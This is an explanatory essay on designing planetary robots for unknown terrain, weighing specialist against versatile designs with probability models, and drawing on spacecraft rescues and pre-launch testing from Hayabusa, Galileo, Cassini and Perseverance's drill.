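The versatile rover covers 60 kilometres. The specialist's average falls to the same distance when p is about 0.11%, or one trap in roughly 890 days. When p is higher, the versatile rover goes further on average. At 0.11%, the specialist still has a 32% chance of lasting all 1,000 days and covering 100 kilometres, and it goes further than the versatile rover in about half of missions.

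The threshold depends heavily on mission length. For a 100-day mission, it is about 1.1% a day instead of 0.11%, because the specialist has less time to get trapped. Slow escapes matter much less. If every escape took 39 days, as Opportunity's did, the threshold would rise only from 0.11% to about 0.12%.

Experience on Mars suggests a rate below this threshold. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity operated for a total of roughly 7,000 Martian days, counting Spirit's days until it stopped driving and Opportunity's until its mission ended. Counting one sand trap for each gives a rate of about 0.03% a day. With only two events, a standard 95% interval is wide, from about 0.003% to 0.10%, but even its top is slightly below 0.11%. With these speeds, an ordinary rover was the right choice for Mars. The estimate reflects the drivers' care in avoiding sand, and it is of little use for Enceladus.

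### Extra joints can fail too

The example has so far assumed that the versatile rover's extra parts add no risk of failure. If they add a 0.05% chance of fatal failure each day, the rover's average distance drops from 60 to 47 kilometres, and the threshold rises from about 0.11% to about 0.17%.

A failure rate of 0.05% a day gives the versatile rover only a 61% chance of surviving 1,000 days. Even that rate requires very reliable parts. If the rover has 40 extra joints and a failure in any of them is fatal, each joint can fail only once in 80,000 days on average.

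A robot's reliability depends more on whether it can tolerate a joint failure than on how many joints it has. If each joint has a 99% chance of lasting the mission and joints fail independently, a robot that needs all 10 of its joints has a 90% chance of finishing, while one that needs all 48 has a 62% chance. If the 48-joint robot can lose any one joint and still finish, its chance rises to 92%, and if it can lose any two, to 99%. Being able to lose one joint also helps the 10-joint robot, raising its chance to 99.6%.

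EELS has some of this tolerance. When the screw on one module broke during a test on snow, the robot finished the planned tests with the other nine modules, but only after the team had removed the broken screw by hand. A joint that jams inside a vent could wedge the whole robot in place, however many working joints it has left. Joints also do not always fail independently, since cold or moisture can reach many at once.

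### Choosing when the chance of a trap is unknown

Before the first landing on a new world, engineers may have no good estimate of p. Suppose they consider two possibilities, firm ground with a 0.01% daily chance of a trap and soft ground with a 0.5% chance. The average distances over 1,000 days would be:

| Design | Firm ground | Soft ground |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95 km | 20 km |
| Versatile, extra parts never fail | 60 km | 60 km |
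| Versatile, extra parts add 0.05% a day | 47 km | 47 km |

Choosing by expected value means weighting each distance by the probability of that kind of ground. If its extra parts never fail, the versatile rover has the greater expected distance when soft ground is more than 47% likely. The threshold rises to 64% if the parts can fail. This rule uses everything people know, but it requires a probability that they may have to guess.

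A team that looks only at the worst case would choose the versatile rover with either set of parts, because even 47 kilometres is better than 20. The team needs no probabilities for this, but it would make the same choice even if the chance of soft ground were one in a million. It would have no basis for choosing if it also considered a hazard that destroys both rovers on the first day.

The least-regret rule compares each design with the best choice in hindsight and selects the one with the smallest maximum shortfall, or regret. With parts that can fail, the specialist falls 27 kilometres short if the ground turns out soft, and the versatile rover falls 48 kilometres short if it turns out firm, so the rule selects the specialist. With perfect parts the regrets are 40 and 35 kilometres, so it selects the versatile rover. This rule can also give odd results, because adding a third design to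 the list may reverse the choice between the first two.

So the reliability of the extra joints can decide the choice even when nobody can estimate how likely each kind of ground is. Engineers can measure joint reliability on Earth before launch, so testing the joints is a better use of money than debating the odds of soft soil. None of the three rules accounts for kinds of ground missing from the table.

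### Why narrow designs can fail so badly

In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson (not the Carlson who studied robot breakdowns) and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a general account of this problem, which they called "highly optimized tolerance". Their best-known example is a forest. A forester wants as much timber as possible, but sparks start fires that spread through connected trees. Firebreaks limit the damage but use up land. If the forester knows where sparks usually land, the best plan is to put many breaks there and leave large unbroken stands elsewhere. This forest yields a lot of timber and copes well with the usual sparks, but if the pattern changes, one spark can burn a huge area. Carlson and Doyle called such systems "robust, yet fragile".

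Their mathematics describes a designer who divides a limited resource among several hazards. In a simple version, hazard i has probability pᵢ and receives protection rᵢ, and the loss it causes is 1/rᵢ. The designer minimizes the expected loss, the sum of pᵢ/rᵢ, for a fixed total amount of protection. The best solution makes each rᵢ proportional to the square root of pᵢ, so a hazard that is 100 times as likely as another gets 10 times as much protection.

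Suppose a rover's designers expect 99% of its difficulties to come from rocks and 1% from soft sand. The formula gives rocks 91% of the protection and sand 9%, for an expected loss of 1.2 units, which is 40% lower than the 2.0 units expected if the protection were split equally. But if half of the difficulties come from sand, the optimised rover's loss rises to 6.0, three times that of the evenly protected rover, which stays at 2.0. A hazard that the designers never thought of gets no protection.

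This fits InSight's mole, which its designers tuned for loose sand but which hit a thick crust. It also fits the Sample Recovery Helicopter, although in that case the forecast is based on close-up photographs of the actual site.

Other parts of the theory are harder to apply. Carlson and Doyle used it to explain why losses in many complex systems follow a power law, with many small losses and a few enormous ones. A few dozen planetary robots are too few to test for that pattern, and no accident can destroy more than the whole mission. Real spacecraft are also not fully optimised, because engineers distrust their forecasts and add safety margins.

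Versatility does not remove the problem either. EELS 1.0 has 30 degrees of freedom, but its movement on the glacier still depended on the shape of its screw threads. The team first fitted it with short metal screws that had worked well on an ice rink. On the glacier's loose, porous surface, these screws churned up the ice and left the robot resting on its belly. Longer plastic screws drove it forwards but did not resist sideways slipping well.

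### Specialists and generalists in nature

In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono and colleagues compare today's spacecraft to pandas, which eat almost nothing but bamboo, and the ones they want to build to rats, which live nearly everywhere. In the 1960s, the ecologist Richard Levins modelled when natural selection favours specialists and when it favours generalists, and found that it favours generalists only under particular conditions.

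Levins plotted each possible body type as a point on a graph, with its success in one environment on one axis and its success in another on the other. In a similar graph for robots, a wheeled machine might score 100 on firm ground and 10 on soft ground, and a crawling machine the reverse. If a mission spends half its time on each, either specialist averages 55. A compromise design tends to beat that average when the two environments are fairly similar, for example by scoring 70 on both. When they are very different, a compromise might score only 40 on both, which is worse than either specialist's average.

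The pattern of change also matters. Levins called an environment fine-grained if each animal meets both conditions during its life, so its successes average out as in the example above. In a coarse-grained environment, an animal or a whole generation meets only one condition. When good and bad generations alternate, population growth multiplies from one to the next, so the relevant average is the geometric mean. A pure specialist then scores √(100 × 10), or about 32, which is less than the poor compromise's 40. A population split evenly between the two specialists does better than both, scoring 55 in every generation.

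Robots face the same kind of trade-off. The EELS team tested screws on a separate rig and found that a short screw with a shallow 10-degree thread worked best in the hard blue ice of a shaft wall, while a long screw with deep 15-degree threads worked best in the porous surface ice. Using one screw for both would be a compromise, and Levins's graph is the right way to judge whether a good compromise exists.

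The geometric mean is harder to justify for robots than for species. A species goes extinct if one generation has no survivors, but a space agency that loses one robot can still build others, so it usually makes more sense for the agency to add the results of separate missions than to multiply them.

Levins's simplest model also assumes that each body type is fixed, but Asterix can drive on firm ground and squirm on steep slopes. It therefore does not have to be mediocre at both, though it carries extra weight either way. For robots that can switch gaits, the tradeoff depends on how much the extra weight hurts performance and whether a person or software chooses the right gait in time.

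### Trial and error, step by step, or one attempt

The value of versatility depends on what happens after a failure. *Introduction to One Shot to Glory* (Ono, 2025) divides robotic exploration into three approaches: trial and error at the Moon, a series of increasingly complex missions to Mars, and adaptive single missions to more distant worlds.

Trial and error suited Moon missions because a flight took about three days and NASA launched a spacecraft every six months on average. Engineers sometimes made improvements between launches only a few months apart, so they could respond quickly to an early failure. They had little reason to equip a spacecraft for every possible surprise, since they could equip the next one to handle whatever had gone wrong.

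Good launch opportunities for Mars come only once every 26 months, so NASA could not repeat missions quickly, but it could still design each machine with data from the ones before. The Sample Recovery Helicopter is an extreme example. It can be small and specialised because decades of earlier missions led to close-up photographs of the ground where it would drive.

The same method would be very slow at Saturn, where 22 missions would take 220 years if each waited for the previous one to arrive after a ten-year flight. Ono's table of past missions lists more than ten flybys of Mars but only one each of Uranus, Neptune and Neptune's moon Triton. Sending an orbiter and a lander together helps operators choose a landing site, but the orbiter's pictures arrive after the lander has left Earth, too late to change its hardware. Global maps of Enceladus typically show details of 50 to 500 metres,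 while a proposed lander would cover a few square metres. Researchers disagree about whether Jupiter's moon Europa has blades of ice many metres high.

A single attempt also changes what counts as success. Suppose the goal is to reach one vent 5 kilometres away instead of covering the greatest distance. The specialist from the earlier example needs 50 days and has a 99.5% chance of getting there over firm ground and a 78% chance over soft ground. The versatile rover with the less reliable parts needs 83 days and has a 96% chance over either. By expected value, the versatile rover is now the better choice if soft ground is more than about 17% likely, compared with 64% when the goal was distance. The least-regret rule now favours it too.

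The sacrifices made for versatility are easiest to justify when a mission has one important goal, nobody can survey the ground in advance, and a replacement would take a decade to arrive. They are hard to justify on a well-mapped plain on Mars. But caves and permanently dark craters on the Moon and Mars are still poorly known, so the choice is not always simple there.

Ono and colleagues may still overstate the need for versatile machinery. After Perseverance's first rock sample crumbled, the team changed the sampling procedure, and every later attempt described in *To Boldly Go Where No Robots Have Gone Before* succeeded. When OSIRIS-REx's asteroid proved unexpectedly rocky, its team changed how the spacecraft navigated. In both cases, people changed how they used fairly specialised hardware. That works if the hardware can already perform a suitable action. The team behind InSight's mole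 changed its procedures for nearly two years and still could not get the mole to dig.

### Several tools for one asteroid

China's Tianwen-2 mission carried more than one way to collect material from the small asteroid Kamoʻoalewa (2016HO3). Physics World's *China launches Tianwen-2 asteroid sample-return mission* listed three possible methods at launch in 2025: hovering close to the surface, using a robotic arm, and a brief "touch and go" landing. The Planetary Society's *Tianwen-2* describes a plan to anchor the spacecraft to the asteroid. Anchoring would allow longer and more controlled sampling, but it would depend strongly on the properties of the loose surface material, which nobody could measure well from Earth.

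Tianwen-2 reached the asteroid in July 2026, studied it for five months, and collected its first sample on 5 December. Xinhua's *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (2026) reports that the spacecraft matched the asteroid's rotation from a height of 30 metres, descended, touched the surface, gathered material with brushes and fast-moving gas, and lifted off. This sequence matches touch-and-go sampling. *天问二号探测器首次成功开展小行星采样*, the announcement from China's space agency (CNSA), doesn't mention sampling by hovering or anchoring, but says more sampling may follow before the spacecraft leaves in April 2027.

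So only one of the methods has a reported use so far. The others may still have been worth carrying, because they let the team choose a method after seeing the asteroid, which CNSA calls the smallest body any mission has sampled. But the success does not show that the team needed this choice. A spacecraft equipped only for touch and go might have done equally well, with less mass and testing.

### Many cheap robots instead of one versatile one

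A mission could also get its versatility from the number of robots it sends. In 1989, Rodney Brooks and Anita Flynn argued for exploring the solar system with many small, simple, mass-produced robots instead of a few complicated ones. Losing one would hardly matter to the mission.

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several things that were meant to back each other up. Identical robots are vulnerable to this because they share the same weaknesses. On the soft ground in the earlier example, one specialist has a 78% chance of reaching the vent. If five specialists failed independently, the chance of losing all five would be only about 0.05%. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the whole area has a crust too weak for their wheels, the chance of losing all five is at least 20%, and adding another ten robots would not bring it below that.

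A fleet avoids some of these trade-offs by including different designs, such as a few wheeled robots and a few crawlers. This is Levins's mixed population, and it works best where a single design would be a poor compromise. Sending the robots out one at a time also helps. If the first one sinks into the ground, operators can route the second around that patch, even though they can no longer change its wheels.

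NASA's record with cheaper missions is mixed. Ono and colleagues note that all three failures among the Mars programme's 14 spacecraft date from its "faster, better, cheaper" period. Those spacecraft had separate tasks and were not a fleet of interchangeable machines, so their record does not settle the argument. It does show that a low price can bring a higher risk for each machine, so a fair comparison has to assume that the cheap robots are individually less reliable as well as more numerous.

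Distance further weakens the case for fleets. Robots that travel on one lander all depend on the same landing, and separate landers multiply the most expensive part of the mission. Size is also a limit, because a robot in a vent on Enceladus has to carry instruments and press against both walls hard enough to withstand the jet. The water analyser that JPL built for EELS is 32 centimetres long and fills most of a module. Several small robots could scout the surface and find the best opening, but at least one machine would still have to be large and strong enough to go in.

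## How can a design serve needs that nobody foresaw?

The Mars rover Perseverance has an arm with five joints, which were enough for every task planned before launch. The plan for bringing the rover's rock samples to Earth then changed, and the arm would have to hand sample tubes to a lander. The arm can put a tube in the right place but cannot control the tube's roll angle. Ono and colleagues explain in *Planetary Exploration 3.0* that this forced the lander's engineers to plan a more complicated receiving mechanism.

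The arm's designers had followed normal practice, which is to list what a machine must do and then build hardware that is "just enough" to do it. This saves mass and money and gives testers a list to check, but engineers build no hardware for needs missing from the list.

### Three ways to leave room

Affordance-based design starts from the parts and their affordances, which are the uses they make possible, whether or not the designer intended them. A requirement might describe a camera as a device for photographing rocks, while an affordance description would call it a source of optical data that could also be used to find stars, track the ground or inspect a damaged wheel. Engineers can then look for anything that would block those uses, such as a circuit that discards the raw images. But the list of possible uses never ends. A metal scoop can dig, push, scrape and cast a shadow, and the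 team still has to decide which of these uses to protect.

In set-based design, engineers develop several compatible designs and drop one only when new information rules it out. A lander team might develop one kind of foot for hard ground and another for soft ground until pictures from an orbiter show which is needed. The team has to test every design it keeps, so delaying the choice adds work. It must also choose the hardware before launch, unless the spacecraft carries the alternatives, as Tianwen-2 did with its sampling methods.

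Real options apply an idea from finance, where an option is the right, without the obligation, to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. An engineer pays early for a spare connector, unused memory or a second sensor that may be useful later. Such additions provide flexibility, which *Survey of Flexibility in Space Exploration Systems* (Lafleur and Saleh, 2008) defines as the ability to modify a system easily once it is in service.

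### What an option is worth

Suppose a spacecraft must land on an asteroid that may be smooth or rocky. Laser guidance would return 100 units of science from a smooth asteroid but only 20 from a rocky one, where safe spots are small. Camera guidance is harder to prepare and would return 80 units from either. A third design carries both and loses 5 units of science because the extra equipment displaces an instrument. With this design, the team chooses which guidance to use after seeing the surface.

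If the chance of a rocky surface is p, the expected returns are:

- laser only: 100 − 80p
- camera only: 80
- both: 100 − 20p − 5

At p = 20%, these come to 84, 80 and 91. Being able to choose between the systems adds 12 units, and carrying both subtracts 5. At p = 5%, laser guidance alone returns 96 and the double system only 94, so the second system isn't worth carrying. Carrying both is best when p is between about 8% and 75%. Outside that range, the team already knows enough to pick one system.

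This result assumes that the team learns what the surface is like before it has to choose, and that the extra equipment is safe to carry. If the team learns too late, it has given up 5 units for a choice it cannot make sensibly. If the equipment adds a 2% chance of losing the whole mission, the lower threshold rises from about 8% to about 12%.

The harder problem is that the example names the future use, and nobody can estimate p for a need that nobody foresaw. Engineers can still work out how large the total chance of all unforeseen uses would have to be to justify the cost of the spare part. A tiny chance is enough for a spare memory chip that costs almost nothing, but a spare robotic arm needs a large one.

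An option to change a design later can cost more to use than to buy. NASA designed the Hubble Space Telescope so that astronauts could repair and upgrade it, and the first visit corrected a flaw in its main mirror that had blurred its pictures. Hubble cost $1.5 billion. Lafleur and Saleh put the cost of five servicing missions at $2.25 billion, based on a quoted price of $450 million per Space Shuttle launch. They also cite an argument that reliance on the Shuttle kept Hubble out of orbits that would have been better for science. Few people dispute that the visits were valuable, but whether they were worth the price is still debated.

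### Hardware that software can redefine

Unlike Hubble, a distant robot has to carry its options from launch. Ono and colleagues want as many of these options as possible to be software-defined, meaning the hardware can change function on command. The workshop behind their paper, described in the Keck Institute for Space Studies' *One-shot Outer Solar System Exploration with Adaptive Space Systems*, took the idea from cars whose makers improve the suspension through software updates.

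A design is easier to adapt to new needs when software controls what hardware would otherwise fix. A dish antenna sends a narrow beam because of its shape, so changing the beam would mean changing the metal. In a phased array, a computer controls the timing of the signal at each of many small elements, and operators can steer the beam, widen it or split it in two by changing that timing. Engineers can likewise reconnect the logic blocks in programmable chips after launch. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity had a software-defined thermostat, and it survived a winter it was not designed for because operators could lower the temperature at which its heaters switched on.

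Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, lacked this freedom in its radio. It had to relay data from Huygens, a European probe that would parachute onto Saturn's moon Titan. A test in 2000, more than two years after launch, revealed that Cassini's receiver could not decode the probe's signal at the planned relative speed of 5.6 kilometres per second, because the motion shifted the signal's frequency too far. Ono and colleagues say a software-defined radio would have solved the problem.

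*Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes how the engineers solved the problem anyway. They changed Cassini's path to reduce its speed relative to the probe and warmed the probe's transmitters in advance to adjust their frequency. They also used a test mode to hold the receiver near the right frequency. Cassini repeated the command for this mode every 12 seconds from an empty slot in its fault-handling software. Neither the test mode nor the slot was there for this purpose. The probe's mission succeeded in 2005, although a human error caused the loss of one of its two data channels.

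Machines that push, dig or drive are much harder to repurpose, because software cannot change the shape of a wheel. Designers usually add extra joints instead. Rieber (2025), in *Exploring the Unknown*, concludes from trials of the snake robot EELS that operators and developers could find a gait for any type of terrain. This overstates the robot's abilities, since its tail kept getting stuck on the glacier, and it credits people with finding the gaits. Robots with extra joints also use more energy and move more slowly, as with any versatile way of moving.

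### The principles and their price

The 2026 paper by Ono and colleagues proposes nine design principles for missions that can be attempted only once. Six of them concern spare or hidden abilities, and the paper describes a drawback of each.

| Principle | A mission where it mattered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry more kinds of sensor than the task needs | OSIRIS-REx, cameras | Mass, power, more data to handle |
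| Add degrees of freedom, mechanical or electrical | InSight, a scoop nobody required | Mass, more parts that can fail, more testing |
| Let subsystems exchange power and data | Hayabusa, engine parts | Faults and unintended effects can spread |
| Carry extra fuel, power, memory and bandwidth | Hayabusa, xenon | Mass, wasted if never used |
| Make software and settings changeable in flight | Galileo, Deep Space 1 | A bad update can disable the spacecraft |
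| Do not disable what a part can already do | Juno, star tracker | Wider power and heat margins, looser optimisation |

A star tracker is a small camera that works out which way a spacecraft is pointing by recognising stars. It normally needs to deliver only that direction. The designers of the Jupiter orbiter Juno also left the tracker's raw images accessible, and scientists later used them for research.

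The remaining principles are to treat settings and full reprogramming separately (the table combines them), to prefer standard parts with several functions, and to choose instruments that do not depend on one hypothesis. Cassini illustrates the last principle. It flew through the plume of Saturn's moon Enceladus several times, but its instruments could characterise only light molecules, because NASA chose them before anyone had good reason to expect a possible habitat there.

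### Five times it worked

OSIRIS-REx, a NASA spacecraft, was meant to touch the asteroid Bennu briefly and collect loose material. Its team expected to find a safe area about 50 metres across and planned to guide the descent by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Bennu turned out to be covered in boulders. The chosen site, inside a small crater, was safe across only about 16 metres, which gave roughly a tenth of the area the team had planned for. Lidar could measure the spacecraft's distance from the surface, but this did not determine its sideways position accurately enough.

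The OSIRIS-REx team switched to a camera method it had developed as a backup. Engineers first mapped Bennu closely and loaded a catalogue of surface features into the onboard computer. During the descent, the computer predicted how each feature should look, compared the prediction with a new picture and corrected its estimate of the spacecraft's position. If it forecast a touchdown on dangerous ground, the spacecraft would back away. In October 2020, the spacecraft touched down about a metre from its target. The switch required a long mapping campaign, which was possible because the spacecraft could wait in orbit.

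Hayabusa, a Japanese spacecraft returning from the asteroid Itokawa, came closer to being lost. It had four ion engines. Each had an ion source, which expelled positively charged xenon to produce thrust, and a neutraliser, which released electrons so that the spacecraft did not build up a charge that would pull the xenon back. By November 2009, because of wear and faults, no engine could finish the journey alone. But engine B still had a good ion source, and engine A had a good neutraliser.

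Operators ran the two parts together as one engine. The designers had made this electrically possible by including a bypass diode, a one-way connection between the engines' circuits. Running the parts this way wasted xenon, because gas had to flow through both engines, but Hayabusa had plenty left. It reached Earth in June 2010 with grains of the asteroid. This rescue depended on both the diode and the spare xenon.

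NASA's Jupiter mission Galileo lost the use of its main antenna in April 1991, when the umbrella-like dish failed to open fully. Part of the antenna was in view of a Sun sensor, so engineers used the sensor to help work out what had happened. They tried heating and cooling the antenna and pulsing its motors thousands of times. They could not close the dish and try again because the mechanism could not run in reverse.

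That left Galileo with a small antenna meant for low data rates. One uncompressed picture contained 800 × 800 points at 8 bits each, or about 5.1 million bits. The main antenna would have sent it from Jupiter in 38 seconds at 134,000 bits per second. The small one would have taken six days at 10 bits per second, the rate engineers initially expected. Better receivers on Earth and new signal coding raised the rate to as much as 160 bits per second, which cut the time to about nine hours. New onboard software then compressed the pictures, and a tenfold compression would reduce those nine hours to less than one.

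Galileo's main computer was too weak for all of this, so the team also used auxiliary processors that had other jobs. The spacecraft stored data on tape during each close encounter and sent it over the following weeks. The mission still returned far fewer pictures than planned but met most of its scientific goals. The team had more than four years to prepare before arrival.

Deep Space 1, a small NASA technology test, lost its only star tracker in November 1999, after its main mission had ended. Without it, the spacecraft could no longer determine precisely which way it was facing. Operators first pointed its antenna at Earth by turning the spacecraft and watching the strength of its radio signal. They then took about seven months to write software that let the science camera replace the star tracker. The camera saw a patch of sky less than one degree across, so it usually had to track a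 single bright star while gyroscopes measured the turns in between. This worked well enough for the spacecraft to fly past the comet Borrelly in September 2001, although the team had to give up an earlier target.

The change to Perseverance was an upgrade rather than a repair. A rover estimates its position by adding up its movements, so errors accumulate. If the estimate drifts by 2% of the distance driven, it is 10 metres out after 500 metres. With an error that large, the rover may have to stop because it could be too close to a hazard marked on its map. Matching its pictures to a map made from orbit would correct the error, but that takes a lot of computing.

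The Perseverance rover carried a second, much faster computer, built around a commercial phone processor, as a base station for relaying messages to the Ingenuity helicopter. After Ingenuity's last flight in January 2024, the computer was idle. Engineers gave it map-matching software, and Perseverance can now find its own position without waiting for people on Earth. The computer already had power, heating and a data link to the rover, so the new ability added no mass.

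### The failures are harder to find

These rescues are good evidence that spare capability can save a mission, and in Hayabusa's case cause and effect are almost as clear as in an experiment. The rescues are much weaker evidence that adding spare capability raises the overall chance of success because, as with accidents, people publicize the dramatic cases and not the spare parts that went unused.

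The list of design principles came partly from cases people remembered. The workshop session on these principles followed a talk on lessons from past missions and short talks on surprises and adaptation. Ono and colleagues also drew on older engineering literature and their own judgement, and they describe the list as unfinished.

Two of their own examples of extra degrees of freedom are also less encouraging than they look. InSight's scoop helped to push the heat probe underground but could not make it dig. Engineers used redundant switches in attempts to recover SMAP, an Earth satellite whose radar failed in 2015, but the radar never worked again. Extra hardware gave both teams more to try, but it does not guarantee that a mission will recover.

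Spare equipment can also cause trouble. Morgan lists the six times that Cassini entered safe mode, a minimal state in which a spacecraft waits for instructions, between its launch in 1997 and late 2010. Redundant units contributed to two of them. In 1998 operators switched on a backup star sensor that was misaligned with the main one, and in 2001 a command sequence lacked a setting for the backup computer. In two later cases, which began with cosmic rays, Cassini switched to backup equipment. In this small record, redundancy both contributed to problems and helped Cassini respond to them. None of the six events ended the mission.

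Changeable software has a similar record. Three of the six events came from wrong settings or command sequences. But the ability to change software also helped Cassini's operators, who wrote a new routine to deal with power switches that cosmic rays kept tripping, which had happened 33 times when Morgan wrote. Errors on other spacecraft did permanent damage. NASA lost contact with the Viking 1 lander in 1982 after a faulty update overwrote the data for pointing its antenna, and it lost Mars Global Surveyor in 2006 after a command error corrupted its settings. Both had worked for years longer than planned, which made the losses less serious, but they show that operators can make a fatal mistake even with a spacecraft they know well.

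Rescues alone cannot show whether spare capability is worthwhile, because they leave out the missions lost to its added complexity. Suppose that, across 100 missions, generous spare capability saves five that would have been lost, but its complexity destroys three that would have survived. A survey of rescues would find the five, but the net gain is two missions, minus the science that the extra mass displaced.

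A better study would start with every mission in some period, including those that failed or had no surprises. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would record each spacecraft's spare sensors, margins and connections from documents written before launch. Researchers would then check whether missions with more of these recovered from serious problems more often, and how often the spare equipment caused such problems. Expensive missions would complicate the comparison because they tend to have both more spare hardware and larger teams to use it. Researchers could partly remove that problem with simulated missions, in which they give similar teams the same hidden faults, add the spare features to half of the spacecraft at random, and count the recoveries.

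Until someone does this, the principles deserve different amounts of trust. Leaving raw data accessible, keeping software changeable and reserving some memory add little mass, and most of the rescues relied on at least one of them. The case for carrying additional joints or instruments with no known use is weaker. The camera on Deep Space 1 and the base station on Perseverance had definite jobs at launch, and the camera method at Bennu was a planned backup. Ono and colleagues distinguish such opportunistic adaptation from the built-in kind they propose, so the rescues are largely evidence for the opportunistic kind. Spare hardware also costs money, and an earlier systems report from the Keck Institute for Space Studies associated tighter budgets with smaller spacecraft and less redundancy.

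### A proposed scale

Engineers designing an adaptable spacecraft also have to specify how adaptable it should be. One method is to write change scenarios, each specifying a trigger, the state of the system at that moment and the state it should reach. For example, a rover loses one wheel motor on a slope and must get back to level ground. Ono and colleagues assume that a system able to handle a rich enough set of scenarios will probably handle related ones that nobody wrote down. This is plausible for a second broken motor, but much less so for ground unlike any in the scenarios.

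They also suggest a System Adaptivity Level, a whole number modelled on the readiness levels NASA uses to rate how mature a technology is. At level 1, a subsystem might tolerate a stated percentage change in its environment. At level 5 it might serve objectives of a different kind, and at level 10 entirely new purposes. These levels are only illustrations, and the paper leaves the precise definition to future work, so nobody can yet use the scale to write a requirement or compare two spacecraft.

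The scale will be difficult to define because level 1 describes robustness, level 10 describes adaptability, and the scale is also supposed to cover tolerance of the environment, response to faults, flexible objectives and reuse of parts. Hayabusa's engines could exchange parts but could not have been used to explore a cave, and it is unclear what single number would express that. Researchers could first test the scale by scoring old missions from their pre-launch documents and checking whether those with higher scores recovered more often.

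## What can testing before deployment show?

Engineers verify that a robot meets its written requirements and validate that it does what people need in actual use. InSight's mole passed verification in its test sands but failed validation on Mars. Most of this testing happens on Earth before launch, so its value depends on how closely the tests resemble the place where the robot will operate.

Perseverance's self-driving software and rock drill both went through large test campaigns and have since worked on Mars for years. The driving software has performed roughly as the tests predicted, but the drill failed on its first rock.

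### A thousand simulated drives

JPL required the driving software, ENav, to drive at 100 metres an hour on ground with gentle slopes and few rocks, and at 86 metres an hour on complex ground. The older rover Curiosity averaged 11.6 metres an hour when it drove itself. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, ENav checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead and chooses a path around them.

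The engineers tested ENav's speed with Monte Carlo simulation, which means running a model many times with randomly chosen inputs. According to Ono and colleagues, they first picked thousands of possible landing points and simulated a route from each one to the mission's science targets, using maps of slope and rock density made from orbital images. This gave them the mix of ground the rover would probably have to cross. They then ran ENav's path planner on more than 1,000 simulated drives, and it met the speed requirement.

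A thousand runs are enough to estimate average speed precisely. If speed varies between drives with a standard deviation of 20 metres an hour, the margin of error on the average is about 1.2 metres an hour. On Mars, Perseverance has driven about 22 kilometres with full hazard avoidance at an average of 92 metres an hour. That average lies between the two required speeds, but it combines easy and difficult ground, so it cannot confirm that the rover meets either requirement.

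The engineers used a different kind of evidence, Curiosity's slip record, to protect the rover from wheel slip. They used it to size the safety boxes that ENav checks around the wheels every 25 centimetres.

This method's weakness is that a later slip may be larger than any on record. Suppose the record contains n slips and the rover will make m more under the same conditions. The largest of all n + m slips is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it is still to come is m/(n + m). With 10,000 slips on record, a one-kilometre drive with 4,000 checks would have a 29% chance of at least one slip outside the box. Most such slips would do no harm, because a hazard would also have to be just outside the box at that moment. The formula assumes that the ground in Perseverance's crater is like that in Curiosity's, which was uncertain before landing.

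### Seven hundred cores and an empty tube

*The Sampling and Caching Subsystem (SCS)* (Moeller et al., 2021) lists the requirements for the cores the drill had to produce. Each core had to be mostly solid, with powder and pieces up to 2 millimetres across making up at most 20% of its mass. In test rocks denser than 2 grams per cubic centimetre, the average core had to weigh at least 15 grams, and no more than 10% of cores could weigh less than 10 grams. A drill could therefore pass without producing a 10-gram core every time.

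JPL's specialists chose six types of rock and later dropped one, a pumice. The others ranged from a mudstone that could fail under a pressure of about 1 megapascal to a basalt that could withstand about 250.

Moeller and colleagues, the drill team, write that prototype drills made 700 cores, mostly in tests that did not reproduce the pressure and temperature of Mars. By May 2020, two months before launch, the flight-like drill had made 30 cores, 27 of them at Martian pressure and 15 at −65°C or colder. Testing continued after that. Ono and colleagues also report more than 700 coring tests, but associate them with the final, flight-like test campaign.

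Perseverance drilled its first rock on Mars, nicknamed Roubion, on 6 August 2021. NASA's *Assessing Perseverance's First Sample Attempt*, by Louise Jandura, the sampling system's chief engineer, describes how the team first learned that the drill had reached its full depth of 7 centimetres and that the rover had sealed and stored the tube. A volume measurement and a picture then showed them that the tube was empty. The rock had broken into powder and small fragments, yet the drill's data looked no different from those of successful tests on Earth.

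The team had picked Roubion because its flat, smooth surface made it easy to drill. In NASA's *Roubion*, project scientist Kenneth Farley writes that the rock's orange colour came from iron that had leached out and rusted, and that the loose fragments around it were another sign of weakness the team had missed. The choice reduced the risk of placing the drill badly but probably increased the risk that the core would crumble.

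Testing a wider range of rock strengths might not have exposed the problem, since the test mudstone was already weak. The problem may have depended on how a weathered rock holds together under a hammering drill, which a single strength figure does not capture.

The team looked for a tougher rock for the next attempt. NASA's *The Next Steps for Sampling on Perseverance* also describes a new pause after drilling, so people on Earth could check for a core before the rover processed the tube.

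NASA's mission reports contradict a 2024 statement by Ono and colleagues that every later attempt had succeeded. In May 2023 the team tried twice to sample a soft rock at an outcrop called Onahu. It expected the rock to crumble and, according to NASA's *Boulder Bonanza! Science and Sampling Attempts at the Onahu Outcrop*, moved the rover to get a better drilling angle. NASA reports that the rock still crumbled both times. In 2025 two more attempts on a weak rock left no sample in the tube. MarsDaily reports that the drill also failed on a rock too hard for the bit to get deep enough for the minimum core length of 2.5 centimetres.

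### What a clean test record proves

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

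If all 700 test cores had been good, the bound would be 3/700, or about 0.4%. Thirty good cores from the flight-like drill would give a bound of about 10%. The 0.4% bound means that if p were higher, getting 700 good cores out of 700 would have been unlikely. It does not mean that p has a 95% chance of being below 0.4%.

The calculation also assumes that rocks on Mars behave like the rocks in the tests, and this assumption matters far more than the number of cores. Suppose that 90% of the rocks the rover drills resemble a test rock, and that the drill fails on half of the others because they crumble. If it fails on 0.4% of the familiar rocks, the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.4%. Another 6,300 successful tests on the same types would lower the bound for familiar rocks to 0.04%, but the total would still be about 5%. A few tests on a seventh type could be more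 useful than all of these because they could reveal the crumbling.

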